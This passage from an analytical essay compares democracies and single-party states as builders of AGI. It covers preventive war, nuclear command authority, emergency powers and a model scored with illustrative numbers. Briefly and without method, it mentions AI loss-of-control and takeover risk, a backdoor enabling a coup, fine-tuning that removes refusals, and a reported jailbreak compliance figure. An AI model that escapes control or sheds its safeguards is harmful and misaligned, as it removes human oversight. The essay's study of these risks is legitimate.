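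Whether a rival would attack depends heavily on how much each side would lose. If each side lost 60 of the 100 points in a nuclear war, no shift in power could justify attacking, because the combined loss of 120 would exceed the total at stake. But if sabotage, such as wrecking a data centre through a cyberattack, took only 5 points from each side, a shift of 15 would be enough. This fits *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that rivals would answer a bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. They hope the threat will deter such bids, as nuclear weapons deter attack. But a country whose data centres suddenly fail can't be sure that the attack will stop there.

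Researchers disagree widely about the danger of preventive attack. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash) offers a framework for judging it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Burdette's work at the low end of the range of views and Hendrycks's at the high end. One reason to doubt the danger is that even superintelligence may not give a country complete dominance. Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger than its opponents. Fearon has argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

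A mistaken fear can start a war as easily as a correct one. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may reach very different conclusions about who is ahead. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, introduces the work of Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argued in 2014 that this kind of uncertainty is central to preventive war. Large, sudden shifts in power usually come from a deliberate programme, such as building a bomb. A rival that can see the programme can deter it by threatening to attack. If the rival can't see it, one side may be tempted to cheat and the other to strike on suspicion, as America did in Iraq in 2003. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what is running inside, so a rival may struggle to judge an AI programme.

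#### Can a democracy make a better promise?

Patell and Guest explain why rivals would find American promises of restraint hard to believe, even though Congress and reporters can expose a secret plan. The gains from breaking a promise could be far larger than any penalty, and the leaders who made it can change their minds or lose office. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if doing so seemed to help America.

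Treaties bind later American presidents only loosely. The Senate approved the treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles by 93 votes to five in 1988, and Trump withdrew from it in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. Xi could probably keep a promise for longer, since he doesn't have to leave office on a set date, but hardly anyone in Beijing could stop him from breaking it. A foreign government therefore has good reason to distrust both countries. Openness makes it easier for the democracy to show what it is currently doing, but is much less useful for proving how it will act in the future.

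A more reliable remedy is to change what the stronger side can do. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by giving away some sources of its strength, because this removes its rival's reason to attack. European powers once did this with territory. An AI leader might share computing capacity or access to its best systems. It would have to do so before its lead became overwhelming, and each recipient would add to the risk of theft or misuse.

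### Rivals inside one country

An army and a security ministry, or two factions of a party, can face the same incentive to strike first. If the generals expect the ministry to control an AGI next month and use it against them, they have a reason to seize the data centre this week. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups" by whoever controls a superintelligence, perhaps through a backdoor that a single engineer inserted. Fear of such a coup could provoke another group to act first.

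Inside a country, somebody may be able to enforce a bargain. An American agency that loses a dispute over an AI project can appeal to Congress or a court, and expect both to still exist next year. In a single-party state, the leader usually settles such disputes. That works well while he is strong, but if he dies, his subordinates may have no one whose promises they trust.

After Stalin died in March 1953, Lavrentiy Beria ran the secret police and oversaw the Soviet nuclear weapons programme. His colleagues feared that he would use the police against them. In June, Nikita Khrushchev and others had army officers arrest him at a meeting, and they had him shot in December. The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear bomb less than seven weeks after the arrest. The senior party members restrained a dangerous man, but they had no formal rules for doing so, and they succeeded partly because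 the army was willing to help.

American institutions also once failed to solve a commitment problem. Seven slave states voted to leave the Union between Abraham Lincoln's election in November 1860 and his inauguration the following March. Lincoln had promised not to interfere with slavery where it already existed, and Congress passed a constitutional amendment to protect it there permanently. Slaveholders didn't believe these promises would survive once free states dominated national politics. The country had courts, elections and a procedure for amending its constitution, but these didn't prevent a civil war.

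A faction can also start a foreign war to keep its power at home. In a model by Powell, a governing faction rejects a good settlement because winning a war would improve its chances of staying in office. The danger grows as control of the state becomes more valuable compared with being in opposition, and it disappears if both factions get equal shares whoever governs. AGI could make control of the state much more valuable. Guaranteeing the opposition a share of AI revenue and access to the systems would reduce the incentive to start a war, though the opposition would have to trust that guarantee as well.

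### How one person came to control America's nuclear weapons

The risk of a sudden strike by a rival is a strong argument for letting one person respond without waiting for a committee. America adopted this arrangement for nuclear weapons, but gradually and at first for a different reason.

On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Harry Truman ordered the army to drop no more atomic bombs without his express permission. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restrained the army further by moving the weapons programme to a civilian commission, overseen by a new joint committee of Congress. But the Act also let the president direct the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces, and it didn't require Congress to approve their use. In September 1948 a National Security Council policy paper confirmed that the president would decide when to use them.

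In the 1950s Dwight Eisenhower moved most American nuclear weapons into military custody and secretly authorised some commanders to use them if an attack cut them off from him. Then Soviet long-range missiles reduced the warning time to about half an hour, leaving the president only minutes to decide. The Kennedy administration began fitting weapons with electronic locks, which made it harder for officers to use them without orders. Today the president can order a nuclear strike without asking Congress, a court or the secretary of defence. Officers check that the order is authentic and should refuse an illegal one, but nobody has a formal veto.

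This arrangement developed in steps, not through a single vote. Several of those steps were sensible limits on the military, but together they left one civilian, the president, with very few constraints. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force pulled him out of training and later discharged him.

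In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry attacks the arrangement, arguing that nuclear weapons bypass the two groups whose consent a democracy should need before it goes to war. Congress doesn't get to debate and vote, and the population doesn't have to supply an army of people who could refuse to fight. Her point about the army applies even more widely to automated security forces, which could also act inside the country.

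Supporters of sole authority answer that an enemy might attack because it expected Congress to take too long. A president who can retaliate in minutes makes such an attack much less attractive and reassures allies who depend on American protection. This is a good argument for sole authority over retaliation, but it is much weaker for a nuclear first strike, where there may be time for a vote. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, who are now active on AI, have proposed since 2016 that a president should need a declaration of war from Congress before using nuclear weapons first, but Congress hasn't passed their bill.

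More time and more advisers can change a decision even when one person has the final say. When John F. Kennedy learned in October 1962 that the Soviet Union was putting missiles in Cuba, most of his advisers initially favoured an air strike. They argued for six days before he announced a naval blockade instead. His brother Robert later wrote that with only 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a course "filled with far more risks". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that at ten times the historical speed, the whole crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

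An early AGI takeoff would probably require a few decisions within minutes, such as whether to disconnect a system that is attacking a power grid. The decision whether to put an AGI in charge of domestic policing is not that urgent. But a government could easily treat both as emergencies, and the nuclear precedent suggests that authority granted for the first could spread to the second.

China may have had a slightly more collective arrangement. Outside experts generally believe that a Chinese nuclear launch needs approval from the top party leadership, acting through the Central Military Commission. But the purges have left only Xi and one other member on the Commission, so that check may now be largely formal. Rendall and colleagues worry that a state that feels it is losing ground might go further and let a machine make launch decisions. The Soviet Union built a partial precedent, known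 as "dead hand", so that it could retaliate even if its leaders were dead.

### What America did with its monopoly

From August 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. This is the closest historical case of a democracy having a technology that looked decisive while a rival was catching up.

America had used its first two available atomic bombs on Japanese cities, killing well over 100,000 people. It never bombed the Soviet Union or gave Stalin an ultimatum to stop building his own bomb. In June 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, but it would have kept its bombs until inspections and controls were in place, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The Atomic Energy Act also stopped America from sharing atomic secrets with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. During the Berlin blockade of 1948, America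 sent B-29 bombers to Britain to hint at a nuclear threat, but the planes hadn't been modified to carry atomic bombs.

America's nuclear monopoly didn't stop communists from taking over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, so the monopoly gave Washington much less control over events than some people had expected. The American record is also moderately good evidence that a democracy can hold a great advantage without trying to conquer its rival. Some Americans did want a preventive war, but when the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested one in August 1950, the Truman administration disowned his speech.

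But restraint was easier because an attack might well have failed. America had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, while the Soviet Union had a huge army close to western Europe. A military study in 1949 concluded that the planned atomic offensive wouldn't by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The leader of an AGI project might have a much easier way to disarm a rival, so the case doesn't show that a president would choose not to use it.

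Eisenhower considered the question again in 1953, when the Soviet Union had the bomb but not yet a large arsenal. He wondered whether America might have a duty to choose the best moment and strike first. Powell quotes a letter in which he feared that the permanent cost of deterrence would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". Neither happened, and America paid for deterrence for decades while holding regular elections. But his letter shows how quickly a leader who took democracy seriously could come to think of war as a way to preserve it.

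### Emergency powers

In an emergency, leaders can claim that there is no time for the usual checks. About nine in ten national constitutions have emergency provisions, and a fast takeoff would give leaders many reasons to use them, from a rogue AI system to mass unemployment.

In *Emergencies* (2022), Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt used natural disasters in many countries to test how well these provisions work, accounting for the severity of each disaster. They expected stronger emergency powers to save lives, but found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. Basic rights suffered more where a government could declare an emergency more easily. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power.

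In their comparison of political systems, democracies did better than autocracies, particularly presidential democracies like the United States, which lost fewer lives than parliamentary democracies or autocracies. Rights suffered most in autocracies. These results are correlations, and countries with a history of disasters or weak government may write different constitutions to begin with. An AI emergency might also tempt a leader more than a flood would, because a leader could copy the AI and turn it against the opposition.

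In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied only democracies, from 1974 to 2016, and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. Part of the difference may arise because governments declare emergencies when their countries are already in trouble. The finding still suggests that it is risky for a democracy to lack a working legislature during an emergency.

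American law lets a president declare an emergency easily but makes it hard for Congress to end one. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled against that kind of provision in 1983, so Congress changed the procedure, and a president can now veto its decision to end an emergency. Trump did so in March 2019, after both houses voted to end the emergency he had declared to fund a border wall. A better rule for AI would make each emergency power expire after perhaps 30 days unless Congress voted to renew it. A president would then need a majority in Congress to keep the power, rather than just over a third of one house to sustain a veto.

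An emergency changes less in China than in a democracy because the leadership has fewer limits to suspend. It locked down Wuhan in January 2020 without declaring a constitutional state of emergency. Being able to act that quickly could save lives if an AI were spreading between data centres. But it also means the leadership faces no formal deadline to justify an emergency measure to a legislature or give it up.

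### When a state no longer needs its workers

A state could also change profoundly without a war, a coup or an emergency. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people to function. If AI can do more and more of people's work, each company or ministry has a good reason to replace a few more people, since competitors that do so will be cheaper and faster. No single replacement looks alarming, but institutions slowly lose their reasons to respond to what people want.

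The losses can also reinforce each other. A company that earns most of its income from AI can spend some of that income lobbying for favourable rules. A government that depends on the company's taxes will be inclined to agree, and AI-written news may persuade voters that the change is good for them. Kulveit and his colleagues think this could end with people permanently unable to influence their own future, even if no AI tried to seize power.

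Individual income tax and payroll taxes brought in about 84 per cent of US federal revenue in 2024, much of it from wages. If wages collapsed, the federal government would have to tax AI companies or the owners of capital instead, and worry much more about keeping them happy. China's personal income tax brings in less than a tenth of its tax revenue, so the Chinese government depends less directly on wages. But China's large value-added tax still relies on people having money to spend.

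#### The threat behind the vote

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory of democratisation gives a reason to worry about political rights as well. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), they argue that rich elites gave poorer people the vote because of a commitment problem, which Powell treats as another instance of the rule that explains preventive war. When the poor can briefly threaten a revolution, the elite can promise them higher wages or welfare payments, but the poor know that it may break the promise once the threat has passed. So the elite gives them the vote, which lets them defend their gains later. One of their examples is Britain's extension of the vote in 1832, after riots and with recent revolutions abroad in mind.

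If machines take over most work and policing, strikes and revolts won't threaten the elite much. Law and habit might preserve the right to vote for a long time. But anyone who wanted to abolish it would face a weaker threat of strikes or revolt than any government since the industrial revolution. They would also gain more by abolishing it, because a majority without wages would want to redistribute a large part of the owners' wealth.

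#### What the critics say

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory explains only part of the history. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman (2012) examined transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000 and found conflict over the distribution of wealth in just over half of them. In the other cases, elites democratised for other reasons, such as foreign pressure or quarrels among themselves. Democracy may therefore depend less on workers' bargaining power than the theory implies, and it might survive if workers lost that power.

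Another objection to gradual disempowerment is that people would notice it. If AI systems do what their users want, citizens can ask them who benefits from a proposed law and use them to organise against it. Citizens can also vote to tax AI profits while they still have a working state to collect the tax. This objection is persuasive for early takeoff in a democracy, but it assumes that ordinary people get assistants about as good as the government's, and that those assistants work for them rather than the company that built them.

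Oil-producing countries offer a partial test, since their governments can get rich without taxing much labour. Michael Ross argues in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil has helped autocrats stay in power, especially since about 1980. Haber and Menaldo (2011) compared countries with their own past over a much longer period and found no general tendency for resources to produce authoritarian rule. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remains one. If AI revenue works like oil revenue, then having good institutions before the money arrives matters a great deal. But even with oil money, Norway still needed its citizens to work and serve in the army.

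Mass automation would affect the two systems differently because Chinese citizens can't vote the party out. The party's fear of strikes and protests is one of their few sources of influence. If they lost that influence, the party would probably be more secure once machines could do most of the policing, but a sudden loss of jobs before then could endanger it. In August 2023, after youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent, the government stopped publishing the figures for several months, which suggests that it was worried about them.

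### Which system breaks first?

Rich democracies have historically been stable. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi studied 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 in *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997). No democracy in their data collapsed with an income per person above $6,055 at 1985 prices, which was Argentina's level just before its coup of 1976. Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years above that level. The poorest democracies, with incomes per person below $1,000, had an expected life of about eight years.

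A record of no collapses in 736 years is still reasonably consistent with a risk of up to about 0.4 per cent a year, assuming the risk was the same and independent each year. That risk is low, but the estimate is based on ordinary years and may not hold during rapid change.

Later research cast doubt on the finding. Acemoglu and Robinson, with Simon Johnson and Pierre Yared (2008), found that the link between income and democracy largely disappeared when they compared each country with its own past, which suggests that older causes may have made some countries both rich and democratic. Hungary's income is far above the old threshold, yet V-Dem stopped classing it as a democracy in its 2020 report. The cause was executive aggrandisement, which studies that look for sudden collapse can easily miss.

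There are good reasons to doubt that rich democracies would be as stable in a takeoff as they have been in the past. One explanation for their stability is that people in a rich country live well even when their party loses, but AGI could make losing much worse for them. Average income could also soar while most people's wages fell, leaving a country rich on average but without the contented majority that may have protected earlier democracies. None of the countries in the study had an economy that machines could run almost by themselves.

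Single-party states have a long record of survival too, but they lack a reliable way to replace a leader. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell (2014) studied 961 European monarchs who ruled between 1000 and 1800. Monarchs were less likely to be deposed where the eldest son automatically inherited, because the elite knew whom to back and a young heir could wait for the throne. A modern party leader has no such heir, and naming one creates the crown-prince problem, in which the chosen successor may try to take power early.

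This weakness is easy to exaggerate. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz counted 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and the regime survived in 92 per cent of cases. Senior officials usually have too much to lose from a public fight. However, the officials in those cases were mostly dividing up jobs and money, which they could share out again later. If the next leader will control an AGI that might keep him in power permanently, senior officials will have much more reason to fight over the succession. Beria's colleagues faced a similar risk, and they moved against him before they could find out what he would do.

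A single-party state seems more likely to suffer a sudden, unpredictable breakdown in its leadership, while a democracy seems more likely to lose its restraints on power gradually, during an emergency or around an election whose loser expects never to regain office. It is hard to say which would happen first. The democracy probably has the advantage in the early months, while the state still needs people and the leader still expects to hand over power. It also has a better way to deal with the economic shock.

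Elections let a country change its economic order without removing the whole regime. In the Great Depression, American voters replaced Herbert Hoover with Franklin Roosevelt in 1932, when about a quarter of the workforce was unemployed. Within three years Congress had created old-age pensions and unemployment insurance and protected the right to join a union. The commenter on the 2025 thread who imagined a basic income after AGI expected something similar. But voters can also choose a dictator who promises a different economic order. The Nazi Party became the largest party in Germany's 1932 elections and destroyed the country's democracy the next year.

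China has also changed its economic order peacefully. After 1978 Deng Xiaoping introduced markets while the party stayed in control, and hundreds of millions of people escaped poverty. But this happened only after Mao had died and his closest allies were in prison. Mikhail Gorbachev tried to reform the Soviet economy from 1985, and by the end of 1991 both the ruling party and the country were gone. A single-party state can adapt very fast when its leader wants to, but if he doesn't, change may have to wait until he dies.

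The checks that protect a democracy from its leaders also slowed Roosevelt's reforms. The Supreme Court struck down important parts of his programme in 1935 and 1936, and it began to uphold similar laws only in 1937, four years after he took office. An American government that wanted to tax AI profits to replace lost wages might face similar delays, and four years could cover most of the takeoff. It would do better to pass the tax while most voters are still employed and the owners of AI still need them.

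## Weighing institutional restraint against the risk of a single leader

A single-party state might be better than a democracy at stopping a rogue AI and still be a more dangerous place to build an AGI, because its leader could more easily keep the system for himself. Comparing the two kinds of government means judging how likely each danger is under each one, and how bad it would be. A short formula can combine these judgments, but all the numbers below are invented for illustration.

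### A model with invented numbers

Let D be the harm to expect from a country that builds AGI, on a scale where 0 means no harm and 1 is as bad as permanently losing control of AI. Then:

D = m + (1 − m) × [c × h1 + (1 − c) × h0]

- **m** is the chance of loss of control.
- **c** is the chance that one leader controls the system, if people still control it at all. Courts, legislators and powerful party colleagues lower it, while AI that replaces soldiers and officials raises it.
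- **h1** is the harm if one leader has sole control.
- **h0** is the harm if several people or bodies share control.

Suppose a democracy has m = 0.20, c = 0.25, h1 = 0.6 and h0 = 0.1. If people keep control of the AI, the expected harm is 0.25 × 0.6 plus 0.75 × 0.1, or 0.225. They have an 80 per cent chance of keeping control, so this contributes 0.18. Adding the 0.20 for loss of control gives a total expected harm of 0.38.

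A single-party state might have m = 0.15, c = 0.80, h1 = 0.6 and h0 = 0.2. Its m is lower because the party fears rivals and can halt a company overnight. Its c is much higher because few of the leader's colleagues can still refuse him. Its h0 is higher because even a party that shares power internally allows the public few rights. These values give a result of about 0.59.

| Change to the starting numbers | Democracy | Single-party state |
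|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| The party never loses control of its AI (m = 0) | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Takeoff raises the democracy's c to 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Party leaders share power again (the party's c = 0.40) | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Haste raises the democracy's m to 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| A sole leader does half as much harm (h1 = 0.3) | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| A sole leader does half as much harm, and the democracy's m is 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
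| A sole leader is as bad as a rogue AI (h1 = 1) | 0.46 | 0.86 |

With these numbers, even a party that never lost control of its AI would do worse than the democracy. But the democracy's advantage comes mostly from its low c, and would disappear if emergencies and automated security forces raised that c above about 0.78.

Caution about loss of control can still outweigh everything else. If people keep control, the democracy can expect to avoid 77.5 per cent of the possible harm and the party only 48 per cent. The party therefore comes out ahead only if it is at least 1.6 times as likely as the democracy to keep control. That is impossible if the democracy has an 80 per cent chance of keeping control, because the party would need a chance above 100 per cent. The party can come out ahead only if m, the chance of losing control, is above 0.38 for the democracy.

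Someone very pessimistic about AI might put the chance of losing control of it at 90 per cent for the democracy and 80 per cent for the party. That person should slightly prefer the party, because its overall risk of a bad outcome would be 90 per cent, against 92 per cent for the democracy, though stopping both would be better.

The comparison also depends on how bad a sole leader would be. If h1, the harm from a sole leader on a scale where extinction is 1, is only 0.3, a party with a 95 per cent chance of keeping control of the AGI does slightly better than a democracy with an 80 per cent chance. People who think a dictator with AGI would be fairly bad but bearable should therefore give much more weight to safety engineering than people who think he would be nearly as bad as extinction. Some would set h1 above 1, because they consider a permanent, cruel tyranny worse than extinction.

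### Leaders differ, and some might never leave

An h1 of 0.6 could mean that every leader would do moderate harm, or that half would do little harm (0.2) and half would do catastrophic harm (1.0). The formula gives the same D either way, but anyone who especially wants to avoid the worst outcomes should care about the difference. The people who end up with sole control are also unlikely to be typical politicians, since a leader willing to seize power has already shown something about his character.

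A leader's character can reverse the result. Suppose the democracy's president would be terrible with sole control (0.9), while the party's leader would be cautious and fairly mild (0.3). With the other starting numbers unchanged, the democracy scores 0.44 and the party 0.39. Someone who knew both leaders well might reasonably prefer the party at that moment, but that preference would depend on the party leader's health and mood, and on who replaced him.

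Lock-in makes misjudging a leader much more harmful. If a bad regime has a 5 per cent chance of ending each year, it lasts 20 years on average. If AI cuts that chance to 0.1 per cent, the average becomes 1,000 years. A single figure for h1 has to cover both cases, and it is easy to base that figure only on dictators who eventually died.

### Obedient AI is easier to misuse

The formula multiplies the risk of misuse by 1 − m because a leader can't carry out a plan with an AI he doesn't control. Alignment research tries to make an AI pursue the goals its developers or users intend. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques probably reduce the danger of an AI takeover but increase the danger that people will use AI to dominate others.

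Better alignment always lowers D if c stays the same. Cutting the democracy's m from 0.20 to 0.10 lowers its D from 0.38 to 0.30. But if the alignment technique works by making the AI obey whoever holds the controls, it also makes a takeover by one leader easier. If that raises c from 0.25 to more than 0.42, the whole reduction in D is lost.

The risk from a single leader depends partly on what an AI is aligned with. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish a system whose goals match its owners' current goals from one that follows their goals as they change. The updating system is less likely to escape its owners' control, but it is also more useful to an owner who becomes a tyrant. An AI with a fixed goal of resisting misuse might refuse to help such an owner. But developers want to be able to correct an AI that has learned the wrong goals, and anyone who can correct it could also remove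 its resistance to misuse.

Developers already train their models to refuse harmful requests, even from their own staff, but a small amount of further training can undo that behaviour, and a government could force the developers to do it. The researchers admit that their conclusion is speculative and that they looked at only a few techniques. Their basic point is still hard to dismiss, because a government that wants AI police needs them to follow orders reliably.

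They also argue that social arrangements affect misuse more than they affect a sudden AI takeover. Once a powerful AI that is trying to take over is loose, courts and elections can't do much about it. Whether a person misuses AI depends on who has access and who is watching. If that is right, a democracy's institutions should reduce c more reliably than m, as in the invented numbers. Institutions can still affect m beforehand by making developers test a system or by stopping its release.

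Politics connects m and c in other ways. Putting every laboratory under one office could make a dangerous project easier to halt, but would also give one person more power. A leader whom nobody dares to contradict may not hear that his AI is failing.

Some measures avoid the trade-off. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think outside risk assessments, clear liability for harm and less competitive pressure would probably reduce both dangers, or at least reduce one without increasing the other.

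### People who vote in neither country

So far we have averaged the harm over everyone, but most people are neither American nor Chinese. An AI that perfectly serves one group may give no weight to anyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that nothing then limits how badly it may frustrate outsiders' interests. A president who answers to American voters has more reason to treat Americans well than to care about a farmer in Pakistan.

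The gap between the two h0 values should therefore probably be smaller for a foreigner. If shared control in either country means a harm of 0.3 to outsiders, the democracy scores 0.50 and the party 0.61, a gap about half the original size. A foreigner might also believe that a Chinese leader with sole control would mostly leave distant countries alone, and set his h1 at 0.4. The party would then score 0.47, slightly better than the democracy.

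There is some evidence for that belief. American forces have fought in Afghanistan, Iraq, Libya and Syria this century, while China hasn't fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. But China was much weaker than America for most of that time, so its restraint may not survive a large gain in power. Someone in Taiwan or the Philippines would have good reason to choose a much higher number than someone in Brazil.

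Foreigners can't vote in American elections, but they still benefit from some American institutions. They can read American newspapers, hire American lawyers and learn about an abuse from a congressional hearing. These give them information and occasionally a remedy. Kumari (2026) warns in *AI slow down* that if Washington and Beijing treat AI mainly as a race, other countries could lose influence over the rules for it.

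Forethought recommends giving outsiders major benefits from AGI and credible reassurances about their sovereignty. The benefits would be easier to deliver than the reassurances, which face the commitment problem.

### Should a safer democracy race?

Racing to build AGI can change the risks in both countries as well as which one builds it first. So even if AGI would be safer in a democracy, it doesn't follow that the democracy should build it as fast as possible, though many people draw that conclusion.

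Suppose only the first country to build AGI matters, and the democracy has a 60 per cent chance of being first if it goes carefully and 80 per cent if it races. With the starting scores of 0.38 and 0.59, racing lowers the expected harm from about 0.46 to 0.42. But if racing makes developers in both countries less careful and so adds more than six percentage points to each country's m, it raises expected harm instead. Racing could also justify a secret national project under the president. If the project raised the democracy's c from 0.25 to just above 0.38, the benefit of racing would disappear even if nobody became less careful.

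In this example, the case for racing is weaker if the democracy is already far ahead, since speed then adds little to its chance of winning. It is also weaker if China gets AGI a few months later anyway.

#### Amodei's case for a lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that democracies should aim for a lead of 12 to 24 months. It predicts that in a close race, developers would release models too early and governments would hesitate to regulate them for fear of falling behind. A large lead would leave time for safety work and put America in a stronger position to discuss safety with China. On this view, a lead both lowers m and makes a democratic winner more likely.

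Anthropic also gives reasons to doubt that Chinese AI would be safer. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. American government testers found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when they used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models they tested. These figures are worrying, but they mostly concern users who misuse a model and are weaker evidence of whether the party could stop an AI that was escaping control.

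American developers may not use extra time for safety work, because they compete with each other even when China is far behind. Dario Amodei now accepts much of this problem. In September he argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk without giving up America's lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then proposed laws that would require testing and outside evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first. He also wants talks with China while America keeps its export controls.

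Amodei would require members of his coalition of democracies to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards such as a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home. When he wrote this in June, he was still urging America to adopt that ban. Enforcing these requirements on the coalition's strongest member would make sole control less likely, but it is hard to see how smaller members could enforce them on the country supplying the AI.

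#### Tegmark's suicide race

The best-known attack on this strategy is the physicist Max Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024). It responded to an earlier version in which Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies, or "entente", to gain an advantage partly by "scaling quickly". Tegmark called this a suicide race because he thinks America and China would both lose if either built AGI now, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race at least gains something. His reason is that developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He also thinks the strategy virtually guarantees that China will race too and that both sides will cut corners.

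In terms of the formula, Tegmark sets m close to 1. If m is 0.9 in both countries, the democracy scores 0.92 and the single-party state 0.95, so it hardly matters who wins. A commenter on his essay identified a central disagreement here over whether loss of control is a greater danger than more or less permanent authoritarian rule. People who fear permanent dictatorship most will accept some extra technical risk to prevent it, but people who expect to lose control of any AGI won't.

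Tegmark would let companies build "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific purposes, as fast as they can meet national safety standards. Developers of AGI would have to wait until they could offer quantitative safety guarantees, as makers of jet engines do. He expects America and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft, and to coordinate them later.

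His warning about control looks stronger after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but the attack doesn't show that m is near 0.9. He also doesn't explain what would make a government keep to the standard if it believed a rival was secretly ignoring it. His disagreement with Amodei has narrowed since 2024, because both now want to hold back the most dangerous development. They still differ on whether developers can learn to control AGI while continuing to approach it.

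#### What safety rules cost

If safety rules erased a democracy's lead, it would have to choose between m and the identity of the winner. Scott Alexander estimated the effect of such rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He credited America with ten times China's computing power, which he thought amounted to a lead of one to two years. Testing a model for dangerous abilities might cost $25 million, while training a future one might cost $25 billion or more. After asking people at AI laboratories about staff time and delays, he put the total cost of the rules then under discussion at about 1 per cent of training costs, and allowed another 1 per cent for the next round.

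America's advantage in computing power would then fall from 10 times to about 9.8 times. If every equal proportional increase in computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, the lead would shrink by three to six days. Even if rules doubled the cost of training, America would still have five times as much computing power, and its lead would shrink by roughly four to seven months.

Selling advanced chips to China would matter far more. Astral Codex Ten cites a projection that such sales could cut the advantage to about twofold, which by the same arithmetic would remove around 70 per cent of the lead. Some safety rules might even help America stay ahead, because the security that stops an AI from escaping a data centre also keeps spies out.

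The estimate covers fairly light rules, mainly on testing and disclosure. A speed limit of the kind Amodei now proposes would slow development directly, and a six-month delay would use up half of a one-year lead. If the lead is only two or three months, as Asia Society estimated, the same delay would put America behind unless China also slowed down. Alexander's figures therefore show that fear of China is a poor reason to oppose safety measures that cause little delay, but not that every safety measure would cause so little.

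Export controls carry their own risk, which Alexander's comparison leaves out. Bauschard asks how China would react if America obtained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. If China responded with sabotage or war, denying it chips could preserve America's lead but make both countries less safe.

### An international project

Several governments could build AGI together instead of racing. Forethought tentatively favours a project run by a coalition of democracies, partly because the other members could resist if one government became more authoritarian. The arrangement would expire after a fixed number of years, like the early agreement behind Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, so that members could design something better once they knew more.

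Votes would be weighted so that small countries didn't get disproportionate power. The weights would stay fixed, because a member might otherwise gain votes by creating millions of digital citizens.

If shared control cut the democracy's c from 0.25 to 0.10, its D would fall from 0.38 to 0.32. A project that brought the leading developers together might also reduce the pressure to hurry, but it would leave fewer independent rivals to stop anyone who captured it. If America owned the data centres, its president might take them over regardless of how the other members had voted.

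Forethought doubts that a project open to every country is feasible, since America would have to give up a lot of power. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military was a good way to govern, compared with only 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join a democratic project. That's some reason to start with democracies, but it won't reassure the people left out.

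Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that people are more likely to accept rules as legitimate if they helped to shape them. It points to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which brought both rivals and friends into one system. It admits that compliance is much harder to check in some fields. Talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Inspectors would have similar trouble with a secret AI training run.

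The United States and China could take a smaller step than a joint project. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI talks with Beijing to write joint guidelines for rapid capability gains and prepare ways to verify them. Such guidelines would have little effect on c in either country, but they could lower m in both and make a later agreement more believable.

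### Many competing AIs

Ramez Naam, a technologist born under a dictatorship in Egypt, prefers to spread AI widely. In his 2026 *Plural AI* interview, he argues that concentrated power is the greatest risk and that many competing systems can check one another. He compares AI to the printing press, which rulers also tried to control in the name of safety. He wants developers to use each other's models to look for faults, and defenders everywhere to have tools to protect their own computers.

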